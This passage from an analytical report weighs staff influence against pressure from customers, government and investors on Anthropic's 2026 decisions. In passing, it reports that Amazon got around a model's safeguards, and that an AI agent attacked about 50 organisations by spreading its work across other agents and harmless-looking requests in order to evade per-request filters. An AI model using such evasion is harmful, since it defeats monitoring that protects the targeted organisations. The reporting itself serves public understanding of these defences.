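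That criticism is too harsh, since the essay committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators in, whatever other companies did. But by agreeing with a critic, Amodei also made it harder for other employees to object. An employee who had read Coxon's posts and was considering confronting the leadership now had a chief executive who apparently shared her view. To keep objecting, she would have to explain why his remedy was too weak, which is a much more technical argument. Outsiders had a different reason for doubt. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow, and was preparing to go public.

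### Whether any decision moved

Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon's posts, but he would almost certainly have published something like it without them. Anthropic had promised a statement on pacing while Coxon still worked there, so Coxon may even have timed his resignation to come before the essay.

He could still have influenced the details. The commitment on evaluators addresses the worry he described to Axios about skipped steps in oversight, and a company can add a commitment like that to a draft in a few days. His posts may also have made the essay's tone more urgent. Earlier drafts would show whether either happened, but Anthropic has not published any.

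The training delay came almost three months later, after the July security incidents and much private argument, and Amodei did not attribute it to a resignation. By then Coxon was one of several possible influences, and no known evidence links the decision to him in particular.

The clearest effect of Coxon's resignation was in Washington. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) reported that three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate backed the same legislation. This was partly under way already, since paddo notes that Bernie Sanders had been drafting a bill to pause AI before Coxon resigned. If Congress does pass a law that binds Anthropic, a former employee will have helped to constrain the leadership without having to persuade it.

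### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI has had more public departures of safety researchers than Anthropic has. When Jan Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune that by that August the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term dangers of AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

One reason for the difference may be that Anthropic treats safety work better. Another is that OpenAI's unhappy researchers could move to a competitor with a more careful reputation, as Leike did when he joined Anthropic within weeks. A researcher who leaves Anthropic because they find it too reckless won't find a leading AI company that most people consider more careful. Coxon left the industry, and Sharma talked of studying poetry. Anthropic lost their work, but their departures didn't strengthen a rival, so Anthropic's leaders have less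 to fear from further resignations.

The two companies also seem to treat dissent differently, but a dispute over why OpenAI fired three safety researchers complicates the comparison. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that they had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was his job.

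A month earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had responded to Coxon by calling for "extreme caution", and two of its safety staff had said publicly that the companies should slow down. OpenAI isn't known to have punished any of them. So a company can tolerate frightening statements about AI in general and still dismiss people in a dispute over what they told an outsider. Hubinger and Marks gave opinions and revealed no secrets. Anthropic has not had a public dispute like Korbak's, but it may find one harder to avoid once embedded evaluators talk to its staff every day.

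### Who remains

In Hirschman's account of a railway, the customers who cared most about quality left first, and the same could happen to a company's dissenters. A hypothetical company of 3,000 might have 30 people who would openly oppose the chief executive over a dangerous plan. If a third of those remaining resigned each year and nobody like them joined, nine would be left after three years. Staff survey results would hardly change, because the 21 who left were only 0.7% of the company, but the chief executive would meet much less resistance to his next plan.

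Anthropic probably hasn't lost enough people through such resignations for it to matter yet. Few leavers have publicly criticised its course, and Coxon had only just joined. Unvested shares also reduce departures by giving worried employees a reason to stay. But people who stay for the money have a reason not to annoy those who decide their next award, so they may stop voicing their objections.

Resignations can also make the people who stay more outspoken. Hubinger and Marks had presumably held their views for years, and Coxon's posts gave them an occasion to share those views with millions of readers. People who leave can also continue to influence the industry. Kokotajlo went on to found the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that modelled the effect of Anthropic's training delay. If METR or another embedded evaluator hired a former Anthropic researcher, she could return to the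 company with much of her old access, no shares to lose and a job reporting problems.

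## Other forces on the leadership: founders' beliefs, customers, investors and government

Outsiders can only guess what Jacob Coxon's resignation changed inside Anthropic. They know much more about what happened when large customers, the US government and investors pressed the company in 2026, because those groups put their demands in writing or talked to reporters. These cases show how the leaders behave under visible pressure and how often the founders' own beliefs are enough to explain a decision.

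### Customers and the data retention rule

Many businesses use Claude under zero data retention, meaning Anthropic doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it withdrew this option for its strongest models and said it would keep all traffic for 30 days. It argued that a skilled attacker can spread an operation over many requests that each look harmless. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from the company's September threat report, in which an AI agent attacked about 50 organisations, handed tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A filter that checks each request separately could easily miss such an attack.

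Anthropic expected customers to dislike the rule. According to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic's August risk report described the rule as a real danger to the business, especially if competitors didn't follow, but "essential" for catching such attacks. On 19 August OpenAI announced that it was testing a way to detect the same patterns without seeing customers' prompts.

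Anthropic gave way on 1 September, 12 weeks after introducing its retention rule and within a month of calling it essential. It let eligible customers use Fable 5 with zero retention again until a replacement was ready. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes the replacement, in which customers can keep the data in their own cloud storage, Anthropic's software scans it, and any warnings go to the customer's own security staff. This system reached public beta in late November, which left a gap of nearly three months.

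More than 100 companies helped design the system, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, attributes the reversal to their complaints and to OpenAI's offer. But Techzine's *Anthropic lets companies store AI data in their own cloud* cites a Bloomberg source who said Anthropic had started work on the new system before customers began to criticise the rule. If so, its leaders were anticipating their customers' reaction, much as they might anticipate their staff's. But OpenAI's announcement 13 days earlier probably explains why they suspended the rule before the new system was ready.

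No employee is known to have taken a side at the time. The people who made the safety case for retention presumably wanted to keep it. Shaya Zarkesh, who left at about that time, later listed the reversal among the safety policies Anthropic had given up because of competition. The new system restores most of the monitoring, so the lasting loss may be small. But no Anthropic employee reviews the warnings, so a customer misusing Claude would receive the warnings about its own misuse. Stratechery had suspected that Anthropic would eventually train its models on the retained data unless many customers left. Letting customers hold the data makes that much less likely.

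### The June directive

Two days after Fable 5's launch, Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the Trump administration that Amazon researchers had found a way around the model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Fortune (2026) reports that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about other companies' models.

Officials then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, according to Politico reporting relayed in NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, the administration's former AI czar and a frequent critic of Anthropic, wrote that Dario Amodei had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release several times and that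 nobody had objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company described the flaw that prompted the order as minor and argued that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry.

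This is the clearest example of constraint in Anthropic's history, because the leaders said publicly that they wanted to do something else. The terms of Fable's return confirm it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. Anthropic did this even though every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit in Amazon's report.

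The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its strongest models, staff to work alongside government testers and a share of its computing power. In *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) points out that an open fight with the administration could also have spoiled the company's planned share listing.

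Most of what is known about employees' reactions comes from *The New York Times*. Nearly a week after the order, many employees still didn't understand the reasons, according to NDTV's summary. Some were convinced that the administration was trying to damage the company, Gizmodo reported. So the staff who spoke to reporters seem mostly to have sided with their leaders, or at least not with the government.

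Some Anthropic employees had told Gideon Lewis-Kraus that it would be nice if an external force made everyone take their time. An external order then forced Anthropic to withdraw its best public model, and no employee is known to have welcomed it. These positions may be consistent, since the order covered only one company, gave few reasons and shut out some of their colleagues. Employees might react differently to a law that applied to all of Anthropic's rivals. But in this rare case someone else had already borne the political consequences of stopping a release, so employees who thought the release reckless could have said so with little risk of causing the withdrawal themselves.

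### The Pentagon's demand and the divided investors

Anthropic didn't give way in its dispute with the Pentagon earlier that year. It wanted its contract to rule out using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use", and Anthropic walked away. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply chain risk, and OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing.

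The contract was worth about $200 million, roughly 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*. Hegseth's label was more dangerous, because he said it required every military contractor to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. Amodei replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts, Nolan reported. The State and Treasury departments also said they would stop using the company's products. But Claude became the most downloaded app in Apple's and Google's stores within days, so it was hard to tell at the time whether the refusal would hurt Anthropic more than it helped.

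Investors disagreed with one another. Mathews interviewed six. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but disliked arguing such matters in public, and thought the company had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were doing. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital thought Amodei had done the right thing even if it cost money. These are small investors. Larger ones worked more quietly. Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other shareholders to look for a solution, while Jassy met Hegseth and declined to take Anthropic's side.

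Within a week, Amodei softened his tone but kept both limits. He apologised for his leaked memo, stressed how much Anthropic and the Pentagon had in common, and offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. It is unclear whether he could have reached a settlement by dropping the limits, since a senior Pentagon official said the same week that there were no active negotiations.

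### Whether staff made retreat impossible

The refusal fits the claim about worried staff, since Anthropic's main rivals accepted the same terms. If Amodei had given in, some researchers would surely have resigned, and he must have known that.

Nobody has published an objection that an Anthropic employee made before the refusal. The open letters that reporters mentioned came from OpenAI's employees, many of whom had supported Anthropic's limits. Amodei also had strong views of his own. Mathews quotes an investor who sat beside him at a dinner in 2023 and remembered him being so frightened by the dangers of AI that his body twisted as he talked about them. His 2024 essay argued that democracies should control powerful AI, and in the leaked memo he called OpenAI's approach to its deal "safety theater". He wrote that memo to his own staff, so he may have been telling them what they wanted to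 hear, but he doesn't sound as if his employees were holding him to a position he wanted to abandon.

Another decision that week supports this reading. Three days before Hegseth's announcement, Anthropic dropped the Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause, which had helped it recruit. Staff opinion evidently did not prevent this. The founders' beliefs account for both choices, because Amodei doubted that one company stopping alone would help and feared what governments could do with powerful AI. Staff pressure explains both only if employees cared more about military use than about the pledge. They may have, but the company had also spent a year preparing them for the policy change, whereas the Pentagon wanted a quick answer.

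Staff may also have helped by not asking Amodei to settle. Most held shares that could have lost much of their value in the dispute, and in 2023 OpenAI's employees, who also had money at stake, pressed their board hard. Anthropic's staff are not known to have put similar pressure on Amodei. If the company had hired people who cared only about their shares, he would have faced demands to compromise from inside it as well as from some investors. It is unclear whether he would have given in, but he would have found it harder to refuse.

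Stratechery argues that talent, mission and business are aligned at Anthropic, while OpenAI was "at war with itself" after ChatGPT. On that view, asking whether the staff or the founders caused a decision is often pointless, because they want the same thing. This explanation fits the Pentagon dispute well but the data retention rule less well, since there the safety argument conflicted with business interests, which prevailed for at least a few months.

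### Calvin's list and Amodei's

The table goes through Nathan Calvin's nine criticisms of October 2026 with the answer Amodei gave to each, based on Mowshowitz's summary.

| Calvin's criticism | Amodei's answer |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has a team designing its own chips | Ordinary business, begun before he called for a slower pace |
| It has made deals for $500 billion of computing power | The same |
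| Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks | The same |
| It spends heavily on computing to speed up AI research | The same |
| It dropped its commitment to slow or stop alone when it can't show that a model is safe | Necessary flexibility |
| It was first to adopt a second, weaker compliance framework, with nothing binding on models used internally | Necessary flexibility |
| It told Congress that a misconfiguration best explained Claude's break-ins, and later walked this back | Could have been handled better |
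| It remarked that "you can't do safety from second place" after signing the White House accord | Could have been handled better |
| It drafted a bill that would override much state law and make it very hard for the government to block a model | Could have been handled better |

Amodei thanked Calvin and said something would be wrong if companies of Anthropic's size weren't harshly criticised almost every day. He listed safety choices that had cost the company money over the past year. They included its support for the California AI law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, its strict filters against biological weapons, the Mythos delay, the Pentagon dispute, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. He also counted a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund.

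In Mowshowitz's summary, neither Calvin nor Amodei credits employees with any outcome. Calvin has no reason to, since he is criticising the company as a whole. Amodei's silence can't be taken as evidence that staff had no influence, because he also leaves out that Anthropic's researchers raised the alarm about bioweapons that led to the filters, and that its testers found the hacking abilities that led to the Mythos delay. A chief executive defending his company in public says "we", and a reader can't tell from that whether he overruled his staff, agreed with them or gave in.

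### Speed, and what outsiders get to see

The table lists these cases alongside the ten-day delay to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the end of the hidden limits on Fable 5's help with AI development, the two changes to a release plan with the best evidence earlier in this report.

| Pressure | Who applied it | What Anthropic did | Time taken | Known position of staff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bioweapon warning, February 2025 | Senior safety staff | Delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days | Days | They raised it |
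| "Any lawful use", February 2026 | The Pentagon, and some investors | Kept both limits and softened its tone | About a week, for the tone | None on record |
| Hidden limits on Fable 5, June 2026 | Outside users | Made the limits visible | Two days | None on record |
| Export order, June 2026 | The government, after Amazon's warning | Disabled two models, then added a filter | Hours, then 18 days | Some suspected the government's motives |
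| Data retention, June to September 2026 | Large customers, and OpenAI's competing offer | Suspended the rule, then replaced it | 12 weeks | None on record |

Anthropic responded to its staff's warning about as fast as to anyone except the government. But on this record outsiders look considerably more powerful than the staff, because they made the company undo something it had announced three times, while the staff won a short delay to a schedule.

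The public record contains more evidence of influence by customers and officials than by employees, mainly because employees hear of plans earlier. If employees win an argument before launch, there is no public plan to reverse. Customers and officials usually learn of a plan at launch or later, so any success they have is a visible reversal. Their influence also leaves documents. The government sent a letter, Sacks posted his version, and Anthropic published quotations from pleased customers to show other customers that it listens. The company gains much less by announcing that its researchers had to talk it out of a bad idea, and confidentiality agreements would keep most of those researchers from saying so.

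A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose outsiders hear about 90% of the changes that customers, users or governments force on Anthropic, but only 10% of the changes that staff bring about. The three outside cases in the table would then imply about 3.3 in all (3 / 0.9), and the one staff case would imply ten (1 / 0.1). The totals would be about equal if outsiders heard about 30% of the changes staff bring about (1 / 0.3 is also about 3.3). Nobody knows the real figure, and one more known staff case would double the staff estimate. The hidden changes could also be mostly small, because a large change of plan is harder to keep quiet.

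Government pressure may soon become harder to see too. In June, Anthropic promised to let officials test its strongest models before release, so it will hear their objections while it can still change its plans in private.
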